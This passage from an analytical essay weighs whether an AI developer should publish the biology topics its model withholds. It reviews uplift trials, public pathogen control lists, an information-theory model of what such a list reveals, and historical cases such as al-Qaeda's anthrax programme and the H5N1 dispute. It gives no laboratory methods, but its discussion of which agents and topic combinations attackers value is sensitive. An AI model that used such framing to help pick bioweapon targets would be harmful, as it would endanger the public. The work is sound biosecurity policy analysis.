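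They also found signs of a modest benefit. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In an analysis devised after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The gain was much clearer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based work as those with only the internet. The models available at the time seem to have helped novices more with answering questions than with practical work.

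The low success rate in both groups is more relevant to signposting than the comparison between them, which is about AI assistance. Every participant knew what to attempt and was given a laboratory and materials, yet only nine of the 153 completed the core tasks. Knowing the goal was not enough for most novices. Real attackers would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the separate tasks into one project, but they could spend much longer than the trial's eight weeks and seek training.

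No participant in the trial had to choose a target or was given a list of topics, so the results can't show whether a list would change an attacker's search or choice. Researchers could test this fairly safely with a harmless problem. They could give two groups the same large set of options, show one group a shortlist made by experts, and compare how long each group took to choose and how good its choice was.

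The trial also included no experienced scientists and no teams. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, says the trial directly addressed only the threat of a novice using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The co-author also warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it well. The result still surprised most experts, and several people lowered their estimates of the current risk.

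Even a large improvement in laboratory skill might not raise the overall danger by the same amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This estimate rests on judgement, but it fits the view that attackers face several barriers and that removing one leaves the others in place.

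### Which attackers and which lists

The signposting argument is strongest for people who have laboratory training and access to equipment but have not settled on a plan. They can do much of the practical work, so their choice of topic could matter. Unlike a state programme, they have no team of weapons specialists to advise them. A small group with one trained member might be in a similar position. None of this evidence shows how many such people exist or how many would read a list.

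The argument is weaker for a state programme, which can probably find most of the topics itself, and for a novice working alone, who would probably fail whatever topic they chose. Novices still can't be ignored, because there are so many of them and a few might acquire skills or recruit someone who has them. But most of the danger from a novice with a list depends on whether they take such steps after reading it.

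The most useful list to an attacker would be a short one written by experts that ranked its topics by danger, included little-known ones and gave reasons for each. A long list of broad categories already in official documents would reveal much less, especially if it mixed serious dangers with topics the developer had blocked only to be safe.

Even a list of familiar topics, if worded precisely enough, could show a skilled attacker which questions the model will still answer. That is all such an attacker would gain from the list, since they don't need it to suggest a project. Leaving out obscure topics would give attackers fewer ideas, but precise wording would still show where the restriction ends.

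## What a withheld-topics list adds to public control lists

How much an attacker could learn from a developer's withheld-topics list depends on how much the list adds to what is already public. Official lists of dangerous organisms and equipment have been public since the early 1990s, and expert lists of worrying kinds of experiments since 2003.

### What the public lists cover

In the United States, any laboratory that holds certain dangerous organisms or toxins must register with the government. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* has 63 entries, each a species, a strain, a toxin or a closely related group. The footnotes exclude some weaker variants, so a laboratory can usually tell whether the rules apply to it. The list also gives a rough ranking by marking 15 entries as Tier 1, which, according to the program's *About Us* page, present the greatest risk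 of deliberate misuse with the most significant potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects.

The Australia Group, through which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate their export controls, has a longer list. Its *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) contains 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 22 toxins and two fungi. It also covers some genes from these organisms and ends with a short warning list. According to a footnote there, a very common bacterium deserves special caution because biological warfare programmes have acquired it in the past. Opponents of publication worry about this kind of confirmation, which is already public in an official document.

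The US and Australia Group lists don't match. The United States dropped five agents from its list in January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. Three of them were related bacteria that the Australia Group still listed in March 2026. The difference may reflect the lists' different purposes rather than a disagreement about danger, but a reader can't treat either list as a settled expert ranking.

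The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers containment facilities, fermenters, dryers, DNA synthesizers and several other types of machine, mostly above a stated size or performance. It also controls "technology", meaning the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item, such as manuals, instructions or training. It exempts basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain. Export rules therefore already restrict some methods, but through a general clause that doesn't list them for an attacker.

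Public descriptions of hazardous experiments focus on results. A 2003 report from the US National Academies listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved a security review, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment (Rappert, 2014, *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*). US policy later combined outcomes like these with named organisms. One version applied to only 15 agents and toxins (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022, *Biosecurity in an age of open science*). The 2024 policy also paired agents with outcomes, according to a guide from Texas Tech University.

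That policy is no longer in force. A May 2025 executive order suspended federal funding for the most dangerous research of this type and called for a replacement policy, which was published in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society, whichever organism is used. Most of the seven restate the categories from 2003. The policy describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach", so researchers must now judge whether a dangerous result is likely instead of looking up an organism. It counts an information hazard as a possible harm, but it does not restrict purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved.

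The last kind of public rule applies to companies that make DNA to order. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most screening systems compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the US government's first voluntary guidance on screening to 2010. The Center for Health Security explains that a 2024 framework also asked companies to try to detect sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity but come from unregulated organisms.

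This move from names to functions has been difficult. On 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that companies would soon have to flag sequences for what they do, even sequences that resembled nothing on a government list, and that the promised guidance had not appeared. The government issued a new national policy on 5 November. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that federally funded researchers will have to buy from approved suppliers, which must check their customers and screen sequences of at least 50 base pairs. Esvelt welcomed the policy but criticised the cut-off, which shows everyone where the required screening stops.

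### Methods and combinations

Public lists mostly name things and results. An AI developer may also need to name the knowledge that connects them. A customs officer can stop a shipment of a listed organism, but most questions to a chatbot about the same organism are harmless, such as how doctors treat the disease it causes. To avoid blocking these questions, the developer has to specify which methods, or which combinations of facts, make a question hazardous. The more carefully it avoids blocking legitimate biology, the more of the information missing from public lists its own list will contain.

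What a withheld-topics list adds to public control lists can be sensitive. Smith and Sandbrink argue that computer code, large experimental datasets and step-by-step laboratory protocols can all make misuse easier, and that a detailed protocol may reduce the tacit knowledge someone needs. A topic list would only name such material, but choosing one method among hundreds still reflects an expert's judgement about what matters.

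The older US policy applied only when a listed kind of experiment involved a listed organism. Lewis and colleagues say it is easy to imagine work outside those categories that would still produce hazardous information. If a developer's experts identified such work and named it in a published list of withheld topics, they would be publicly filling a gap in the official lists.

Some of what a withheld-topics list would add is already public. WMDP's six categories and BioTIER's longer list of topics cover more than organisms, so a developer publishing its list today would add less than one publishing before those two lists were public.

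### Counting the information in a list

Information theory uses bits to measure how much a reader learns from a list, and one bit halves the number of possibilities. If a developer chooses n topics from N candidates, and a reader thinks every choice is equally likely, the list conveys log₂ C(N, n) bits, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N.

In a hypothetical case, a developer withholds 40 of 500 topics. The table shows what different readers would learn, assuming each already knows how many topics the list contains.

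| What the reader already knows | What the reader learns | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 40 topics | All 40 | log₂ C(500, 40) | about 197 |
| 30 of the 40, from public lists | The other 10 | log₂ C(470, 10) | about 67 |
| All 40, but not their order | Which 10 are the most dangerous | log₂ C(40, 10) | about 30 |
| All 40, but not their order | A full ranking by danger | log₂ 40! | about 159 |

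Public lists give the second reader three-quarters of the topics but only about two-thirds of the information. The last ten topics are harder to guess because they could be any of the 470 that remain, so each conveys about 6.7 bits, compared with an average of 4.9 for the whole list.

For a reader who already knows 30 of the 40 topics, ranking all 40 gives more than twice as much information as naming the other ten. Marking only the ten worst, similar to the Tier 1 mark on the select agent list, gives much less information than a full ranking.

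A developer could publish a list made up entirely of familiar topics and still reveal something new by showing which ones are especially hazardous in combination. A reader who knows 30 public topics can form 435 pairs from them. If the developer identifies one of those pairs as especially hazardous, the reader learns about 8.8 bits, almost as much as from the name of a single new topic out of 500 (9.0 bits).

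Real readers don't think every topic is equally likely to be on the list. Seeing a topic there conveys one bit to a reader who gave it a 50% chance of being listed, and about 6.6 bits to one who gave it a 1% chance. A trained biologist could guess many of the entries and would therefore learn fewer bits than a novice. The total also depends on N, which depends on the choice of how finely to divide biology.

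### Why bits are a poor measure of harm

Bits measure how surprising a list is, regardless of whether anyone could use it to do serious harm. A list of 40 harmless topics chosen from 500 would also convey 197 bits. Telling someone which of 40 known topics is the most dangerous would convey only 5.3 bits, but it might be the most harmful thing a developer could reveal about the list.

Lewis and colleagues suggest it is better to ask how much capacity for harm the information adds to what is already widely available. By that standard, one new and valuable topic can matter more than many familiar ones.

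A value-weighted measure can take this into account. For each topic, let q be the chance that a particular attacker would choose it without the list, and q′ the chance after reading the list. Let s be the chance that the attempt would succeed, and h the harm if it did. The expected harm that the list adds is then:

Σ (q′ − q) × s × h

The Σ means adding the results for all topics. To get a total, one would repeat the sum for every attacker who might read the list.

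Suppose an attacker will choose one of 30 familiar topics, each with an expected harm (s × h) of 1. A new list adds ten topics, nine with an expected harm of 1 and one with an expected harm of 100. If the list gives the attacker a 5% chance of choosing the most harmful topic, the overall expected harm rises from 1 to 5.95. That topic accounts for the whole increase, because every other choice still has an expected harm of 1.

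Now suppose the tenth topic is so difficult that its expected harm is only 0.2. The same 5% chance of choosing it would reduce the overall expected harm to 0.96, because the attacker might waste time on something that probably won't work. The tenth topic contributes the same number of bits in both cases.

The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a precise list might also raise s by showing an attacker which questions the model will still answer. It also leaves out the list's benefits. Lewis and colleagues want to know how much a piece of information would help good actors as well as bad ones, so a fuller formula would subtract the harm that biologists and defenders could prevent by using the list.

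The main difficulty is that hardly any of the inputs are well measured. No public study appears to have measured how a list of hazardous topics changes an attacker's choice (q and q′), or how many attackers would read one. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some idea of s, but only for novices working on five tasks chosen for them. Estimates of h rest on expert judgement. If the change in q, the number of readers, s and h could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the total could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

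I would not trust a total calculated this way, but the measure could still help a developer compare the entries on one list. The number of readers is the same for every entry, so it cancels out. Experts may also find it easier to say that one topic is ten times as worrying as another than to estimate the harm from either. A developer could also work out how much of its list already appears in public sources, which requires no data about attackers.

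### What decades of public lists can show

Supporters of publication can point out that governments have long named dangerous organisms. The Australia Group agreed on its first biological lists in 1991, according to the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), and still updates and publishes them. In June 2026 the group's chair (Australia Group, 2026) credited "transparent publication" with strengthening norms against chemical and biological weapons, and noted that many countries outside the group use the lists in their own export controls. Governments presumably wouldn't keep publishing the lists if they thought doing so helped attackers much.

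Public control lists provide only weak evidence about what attackers learn from them, since nobody designed the lists as an experiment. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no confirmed thefts from registered laboratories since 2003. This is encouraging evidence about inspections and background checks, but it doesn't show whether the list gave someone outside those laboratories an idea for an attack.

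Serious biological attacks are also too rare for a small effect to show up. If public lists had doubled the rate of such attacks from one every 20 years to one every ten, we would expect 3.5 attacks over 35 years instead of 1.75. Even at the doubled rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing two or fewer, which would be unsurprising at the lower rate.

The public record covers more than organisms. The Australia Group has listed equipment since 1991, and the seven kinds of experiment have been public since 2003. Rappert found that reviewers using such categories rarely flagged anything. Journals of the American Society for Microbiology sent three of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as having potential for misuse and rejected none for that reason.

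The numbers may be low because the categories are too general to pick out particular dangerous work. If so, the categories probably don't help attackers much either. Rappert gives other explanations, including how reviewers describe and weigh the risks, so the low numbers don't prove the categories are harmless.

The history gives some support for naming organisms, equipment and broad experimental outcomes, but much less for naming particular methods or combinations, because the official lists have mostly avoided doing so. The screening guidance that Ram was waiting for would be a closer comparison, since it would have to describe dangerous functions in enough detail for DNA companies to recognise them.

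## What weapons programmes and research controversies show

There is little evidence of what attackers learn from control lists, so people who worry about signposting usually point to particular episodes. Two are weapons programmes that followed a public ban or warning. Others are disputes over whether to publish a scientific finding, which may themselves have made the finding better known.

### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

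The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but left countries free to research and stockpile them. Lewis and colleagues argue that Japan took this public ban as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and that the ban inspired it to develop and use its own. If they are right, the ban helped lead to Japan's attacks in China, which killed almost all the known victims of biological warfare, most of them civilians.

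For this claim they cite *A century of biological-weapons programs (1915–2015)* (Carus, 2017), which reviews what is known about state programmes. Carus warns that even intelligence agencies have difficulty collecting information about these programmes, and that little is available on their extent and character. Establishing why a government started one is presumably harder still.

The story usually centres on Ishii Shiro, who led Unit 731, the Japanese army unit behind the programme. According to Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, Ishii reasoned that a weapon the whole world was willing to outlaw could be useful to a Japan that wanted to expand. This short popular history also gives other reasons for his interest, including his argument that bacteria would cost less to produce than conventional weapons. From 1928 he travelled widely to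 collect foreign research on biological warfare. German agents had already used bacteria for sabotage during the First World War, so he didn't need the treaty to know that such weapons were possible.

Ishii was also trying to win support from his superiors, and an officer doing that might well cite foreign interest in a weapon whether or not it had convinced him. The treaty probably helped him make his case, but Japan might have had a programme without it.

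The Geneva Protocol is closer to a published hazard boundary than a news story would be, because it was an official rule that named what it prohibited. But it named an entire class of weapon, so Ishii could have learned from it that other governments took biological weapons seriously, but not which agents or methods they feared. Even a state that can work out the technical details for itself may respond to evidence that a whole field is worth funding. A developer's list could hardly have that effect today, since it is already widely known that governments worry about biological weapons.

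### Al-Qaeda and the American warnings

Lewis and colleagues also say that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. They cite a 2002 *New Yorker* article by Lawrence Wright, but the best evidence is the 1999 email about the enemy's concerns. The email was among the files on two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller claimed that the computers came from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Cullison and a colleague first reported on the files in December 2001, and Cullison quoted the email in *The Atlantic* in 2004. Wright's article came out between those two reports, so it may not be independent evidence.

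René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce part of the email in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote to Atef on 15 April 1999 that they had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply from easily available materials. This is much better evidence than the story about Ishii, because al-Zawahiri was explaining himself privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to mislead him.

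Pita and Gunaratna suggest he may have been thinking of William Cohen, then the US defence secretary, though the part of the email they quote doesn't mention Cohen. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, gave another explanation for al-Qaeda's interest. He traced it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. If Tenet is right, al-Qaeda was following the example of an attack, and officials could not have prevented that by being more discreet.

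Al-Qaeda was also seeking weapons of mass destruction well before Cohen's broadcast. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, Mowatt-Larssen (2010) writes that, by some accounts, al-Qaeda's leaders were discussing chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. He dates an attempt to buy uranium to late 1993 or early 1994, and the start of the systematic effort to 1998, when al-Zawahiri's Egyptian group merged with al-Qaeda and brought its scientific skills. That December, four months before the email, Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) likewise attributes al-Qaeda's work to a longstanding ambition.

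Al-Qaeda probably already wanted to kill large numbers of people, and the warnings probably made biological weapons look like a practical way to do it. These accounts conflict with al-Zawahiri's only if he meant that the warnings created that desire. In the causal chain behind signposting, the warnings would have changed what the attackers believed and perhaps what they chose to work on.

The warnings overstated how easy the work would be. Al-Qaeda began its programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. According to Pita and Gunaratna, its first microbiologist couldn't get the materials he needed and complained about a lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A second man took over, but the group had to abandon its laboratory after the invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001. Part of what attracted al-Qaeda was therefore an exaggeration rather than an information hazard,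 and officials could have avoided it without keeping anything secret.

Analysts disagree about how far al-Qaeda's programme got. Mowatt-Larssen calls the anthrax project sophisticated, while another article from the Combating Terrorism Center describes the group's research into these weapons as strictly amateur. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the biological programme was further ahead than intelligence agencies first thought. But there is no good evidence that al-Qaeda ever produced a usable biological weapon.

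The email supports the worry about loud public warnings more than the worry about detailed lists. Al-Zawahiri was responding to repeated statements by prominent people that a whole class of weapon was deadly and easy to make. A dry technical list would draw less attention, unless it made the news.

### Mousepox and bird flu

Lewis and colleagues warn that trying to make a finding secret at a late stage can be counterproductive, because a public row spreads the information and shows attackers which approaches experts consider particularly dangerous. The row may also reward scientists who want notoriety or citations.

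The first case began in Australia, where researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. The researchers published the result in 2001, and people immediately worried that someone might do something similar with smallpox.

The Australian government had considered whether publication was safe and decided that it was, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics thought the paper could only help someone do harm. A second group at the same institution said that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. If the result was predictable, experts learned little from the paper, though other readers may have learned a good deal. Some specialists thought the paper was useful because it showed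 that a smallpox vaccine might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs.

*New Scientist* reported the finding in January 2001 under the headline "Killer mousepox virus raises bioterror fears". Rappert describes how people who wanted more oversight then used the finding as a leading example. They included George Poste, who chaired a US defence department task force on bioterrorism and called on biology to "lose its innocence". It is hard to argue for restricting a type of research without mentioning it, so some of the mousepox paper's fame came from people who wanted scientists to be more careful.

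In the second case, officials tried to hold back details. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his group had altered H5N1, a bird flu that is often fatal to people, so that it spread between laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group had reached a similar result. A board that advises the US government on biosecurity reviewed the papers the two groups had submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. Rappert writes that the board favoured publishing them without certain details, whereas Lewis and colleagues write that it recommended not publishing them.

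A long international dispute followed. About 40 flu researchers agreed to a year-long pause in such work, and the Dutch government tried to use export controls to restrict the information. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, who had heard some unpublished information about the experiments, concluded that the papers should be published in full once public communication had been dealt with. Both appeared in full that year.

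By the time the board gave its advice, a conference audience already knew the main result. Removing details could still have kept the method from people unable to work it out themselves, but it couldn't withdraw the idea, and the dispute kept that idea in the news for months. In Bostrom's terms, the board's attempt to reduce a data hazard came with a larger attention hazard. That trade may be sensible for a laboratory method, but it makes less sense for a list of topics, which contains no method to remove.

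The full papers also had a defensive use, because health agencies could check wild flu viruses for the changes the two groups had found. They had reason to do so, since 454 of the 860 people with confirmed H5N1 infections between 2003 and early 2018 had died. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors" in this case, because secrecy would have made the wild virus harder to monitor.

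It is unclear how much of the attention came from the attempt to hold back details. The mousepox paper became famous even though nobody suppressed it. Both findings were alarming enough to make news by themselves.

Esvelt thinks the underlying problem is that scientists discuss safety only after they have done the work. He suggests that the researchers who assembled a horse virus could have reported its promise as a vaccine without mentioning where the virus came from, if other experts had been able to advise them in time. An AI developer has an advantage because it can decide quietly and in advance how much of its boundary to publish. It would lose that advantage if it published a detailed list and withdrew it after complaints, because people would infer from the withdrawal that any surviving copy was worth reading.

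### A toxin that turned out to be treatable

The dispute over botulinum toxin H shows a drawback of secrecy. Botulinum toxin was already on the Australia Group and US select agent lists when, in 2013, researchers reported a new type that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise. Scientists normally place genetic sequences in a public database, but the researchers asked to publish without doing so because an attacker might use the sequence. The journal agreed on the grounds that no antitoxin yet existed.

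This kept the sequence from attackers, but also from most of the laboratories that could have developed a treatment or checked the claim. The researchers eventually shared strains of the bacterium with other laboratories, which found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Those laboratories published their findings in 2016, about two years after the original papers appeared in print.

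The original researchers can't be blamed for acting on what they believed at the time. If no treatment had existed, few people would have wanted the sequence on an open website. But they could have given it promptly to trusted laboratories. Instead, they created an attention hazard by announcing a frightening new toxin while withholding what other scientists needed to find out whether it was as dangerous as it sounded. This delayed the correction that would have reduced the hazard.

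A commentary on the later findings called it unethical to hinder competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. As with the AI companies, outsiders often can't tell whether a scientist's real motive is safety.

A developer could make a similar mistake by blocking a topic because of a threat that turns out to be small. If the list is secret, the specialists who would recognise the mistake may never see it. Mistakes on a topic list are easier to correct than mistakes about a toxin, provided the developer shows the list to the right people. A specialist may be able to judge an entry just by reading it, whereas checking a toxin requires a sequence or a sample.

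### Naming dangers on purpose

Some scientists name hazards so that others can guard against them. *Ranking the risk of animal-to-human spillover for newly discovered viruses*, published by Grange and colleagues in 2021, scored 887 wildlife viruses by how likely they were to jump to people. Anyone could consult the ranking online. The top 12 viruses were all already known to infect people, but several newly discovered viruses ranked above others known to infect people.

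Some virologists criticise projects of this kind because they doubt that anyone can predict which animal virus will cause the next pandemic. Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* in 2018 that money would be better spent on watching for new infections in people. Biosecurity researchers worry instead that an attacker would learn from an accurate prediction which virus to make.

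These objections are in tension. If the predictions are poor, they don't help health agencies much, but they would also mislead an attacker, and better predictions would be more useful to both. The spillover ranking is also an imperfect guide to weapons, because a virus that can jump from an animal to a person may be unable to spread between people.

The dispute was sharpest over DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme that the US Agency for International Development announced in 2021 to look for unknown viruses in wildlife. Critics argued that collecting and studying the viruses could cause an accident, and that identifying the most dangerous ones could help an attacker. The agency ended the programme early, as the *BMJ* reported in 2023. Accidents were a large part of the concern, so the decision is weak evidence of how dangerous a public ranking of viruses is.

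The warning about mirror bacteria came much earlier in a technology's development. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed or right-handed form, and every known organism uses the same set of forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They thought scientists were at least a decade away from being able to create one. Some of them had previously worked towards mirror life.

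Publishing the warning about mirror bacteria could have given someone the idea of building one. A good reason to publish anyway was that the people closest to building one were well-meaning scientists who didn't know the danger, and a confidential warning could hardly have reached all of them or the organisations that might fund them. An attacker could also do nothing with the idea for years. The main harm may come later, if the work becomes easy, because the reason someone might want to do it will already be widely known.

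An AI developer's list of topics its model withholds differs from the mirror-life warning in two ways. Many of the topics may be usable now, and a developer can often keep its model from explaining a topic without telling every biologist to avoid it. The argument for the mirror-life warning therefore supports publishing warnings about broad dangers that researchers might create by accident more than publishing a complete list of withheld topics.

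### Why a few cases can't give a rate

None of these accounts traces an attack or attempted attack to a published control list, and no other public account appears to. Al-Zawahiri's email recommended books and journal articles. In 2003 *Science* listed 11 books and 21 papers found at an al-Qaeda camp near Kandahar, nearly all from the 1950s and 1960s. Anthrax was on official control lists when al-Qaeda chose it, but it had also been on American television, so its presence on the lists doesn't show that the idea came from them. The US Justice Department blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have had little need for a list.

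This is only weak evidence that control lists are harmless. Attackers rarely record how they chose a weapon, and investigators have more urgent questions to ask them. Al-Zawahiri's explanation is public only because a reporter happened to buy the computer that contained it.

The rate at which warnings or lists lead to attempts is harder still to estimate. Suppose that there were 10,000 public warnings about biological weapons in the 1990s. If one in 10,000 led a group to start a programme, there would be one programme to find. If one in 100 did, there would be 100, but outsiders might still have documents from only one of them. Historians would tell the same story about al-Qaeda in either case, although the second rate is 100 times the first. (All these numbers are invented.)

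The scientific disputes are just as selective. Rappert notes that people have repeatedly cited the same few experiments since 2003, even though the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research after 2001. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged only two grant applications for possible misuse between 2009 and early 2014, and turned both down on scientific grounds. The mousepox and H5N1 experiments are well known because people argued about them, so they are a poor sample of the research an attacker might read.

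The missing cases could change the answer in either direction. There may be no record of people who took an idea from a published paper and failed, or of people who read an official warning, saw how difficult the work was and gave up. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose a set of lists or warnings before knowing what followed them, then look for changes in behaviour after each one.

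## What studies of other published lists and warnings measured

Researchers in other fields have measured how often naming a danger changes what people do, which a handful of famous cases can't show. In those fields, the behaviour is common enough to count and there is something to compare it with. The results give some idea of when naming a thing draws people to it and when it makes no visible difference, though nobody in these studies was looking for a weapon.

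### Banned books

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress something makes it better known. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to limit views of a photograph of her house led more people to look at it. Recent book bans in American schools and public libraries test the effect better than most anecdotes do, because each ban has a date and libraries record their loans.

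Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, studied loans in 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022. They focused on the 25 titles that schools and libraries had banned most often, and compared them with 349 books on other subjects that people had been borrowing at a similar rate. The titles were first banned in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each title's loans after its first ban with the change for the comparison books.

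Over the next six months, loans of the 25 banned titles rose by about 12% relative to the comparison books, and by 11% even in states that had no bans. Loans of the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the result was similar when the comparison books covered the same subjects as the banned ones.

The other 443 banned titles in the data gained an estimated 1% or so, which could easily be chance, and the margin of error makes a rise of more than 3% unlikely. Among the top 25, titles by less experienced authors gained about 25%, while those by more experienced authors didn't gain. Splitting the books by how visible they were on Twitter gives almost the same pattern.

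The simplest explanation is that readers who heard about a ban learned of a book they hadn't known about. This supports the idea that a list's effect depends on how much it adds to what readers already know. It also suggests that a list of familiar topics on a page few people visit would attract little extra interest. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found no increase for other books by the same authors or in the same subject categories.

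Long lists may also dilute attention. About 80% of the banned titles were banned only in batches of eight or more, whereas the top 25 were much more likely to be banned alone. But the top 25 were also banned more often and got more news coverage, so these data can't show how much the length of the list mattered.

The main weakness is that the 25 titles were chosen because they were high-profile, so the 12% figure doesn't apply to an ordinary ban. The loan records also covered whole states, so the researchers couldn't see what happened in the libraries that removed a book. Some people may have borrowed a banned book as a protest, which has no obvious equivalent for hazardous biology. Records from Seattle suggest that protest doesn't explain all of the extra borrowing. Children there borrowed about 19% more of the banned books after bans elsewhere, and most of the increase came from children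 who hadn't recently borrowed books about race or gender.

### Blocked websites in China

On 29 September 2014 the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. The block shows what people do when they lose access to something, rather than when they read a list, but it is still relevant because developers also impose blocks.

Researchers counted the people who posted to Instagram from mainland China in a sample of location-tagged posts. The daily average fell from 6,368 before China blocked Instagram to 3,376 afterward. There was no Streisand effect for Instagram itself, since nearly half of its users there left and the block didn't attract new ones.

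The people who stayed needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets around the block. One VPN app went from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China in one day. A VPN also opens every other blocked site, and the number of new Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, although Twitter had been blocked since 2009. Views of censored political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia also rose. The researchers call this a gateway effect, because people who only wanted their photographs back gained access to material the government cared about much more.

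Hong Kong served as the comparison because its internet users were not behind the firewall, and Twitter use there did not jump. The main weakness is that large protests had begun in Hong Kong three days earlier, and the government allegedly blocked Instagram because of them. The protests probably don't explain most of the increase, because mainland Twitter use did not rise significantly during their first two days and most of the accounts that new users followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. Still, *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people also evaded censorship more during the pandemic, so a crisis alone may have some of this effect.

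Something similar could happen with AI models. A biologist whose usual model abruptly stops answering routine questions might switch to one that has weaker safeguards and would also answer hazardous questions. The researchers expected gateway effects to be strongest when a block is sudden, people lack a permitted substitute, and they are unlikely to be punished for evading the block. Publishing the boundary in advance would at least make the block less sudden.

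In a field experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave people in China free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead them to obtain politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement led to a lasting increase in how much they obtained. Participants told other people only a little of what they learned.

The first result gives some support to those who favor publication, because it suggests that most people will ignore a sensitive document that nobody points out to them. Opponents can reply that a list of withheld topics draws attention to sensitive material. The experiment is limited evidence for either side, because most participants, unlike an attacker, apparently weren't already trying to find something.

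### Reports of suicide and videos about car theft

Media reports of suicide are a closer parallel, because the outcome is a grave act and a report may affect how someone carries it out. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared the number of deaths before and after such reports, over at most two months. Its main analyses used 20 studies.

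| Type of report | What the researchers counted | Change | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 13% rise | 8% to 18% | 14 |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method reported | Suicides by the same method | 30% rise | 18% to 44% | 11 |
| Suicide in general | All suicides, for each additional article | 0.2% rise | 0.3% fall to 0.8% rise | 5 |

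The 13% rise is in all suicides and the 30% rise is only in suicides by one method, so the two figures don't show that naming the method more than doubles the effect. A 30% rise in a small number can mean fewer additional deaths than a 13% rise in a large one. Neither figure compares reports that named a method with reports that left it out, which is the comparison needed to measure signposting. The 30% figure also doesn't show how many of the people in that increase would otherwise have died by another method.

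In their analysis of methods, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded studies of new methods that had accounted for less than 5% of suicides before the reports. This was reasonable because such studies usually cover longer periods. But a new method is the closest equivalent to an obscure topic on a developer's list, so the 30% figure mostly reflects the effect of reminding people of methods they already knew about.

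Many of these studies also used the same population a few weeks earlier as the comparison group, so another event at the same time could have affected the result. The results varied widely, and the researchers saw signs that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published. The near-zero result for general reporting doesn't rule out harm from certain kinds of article, because it combines harmful reports with ones that may have been protective.

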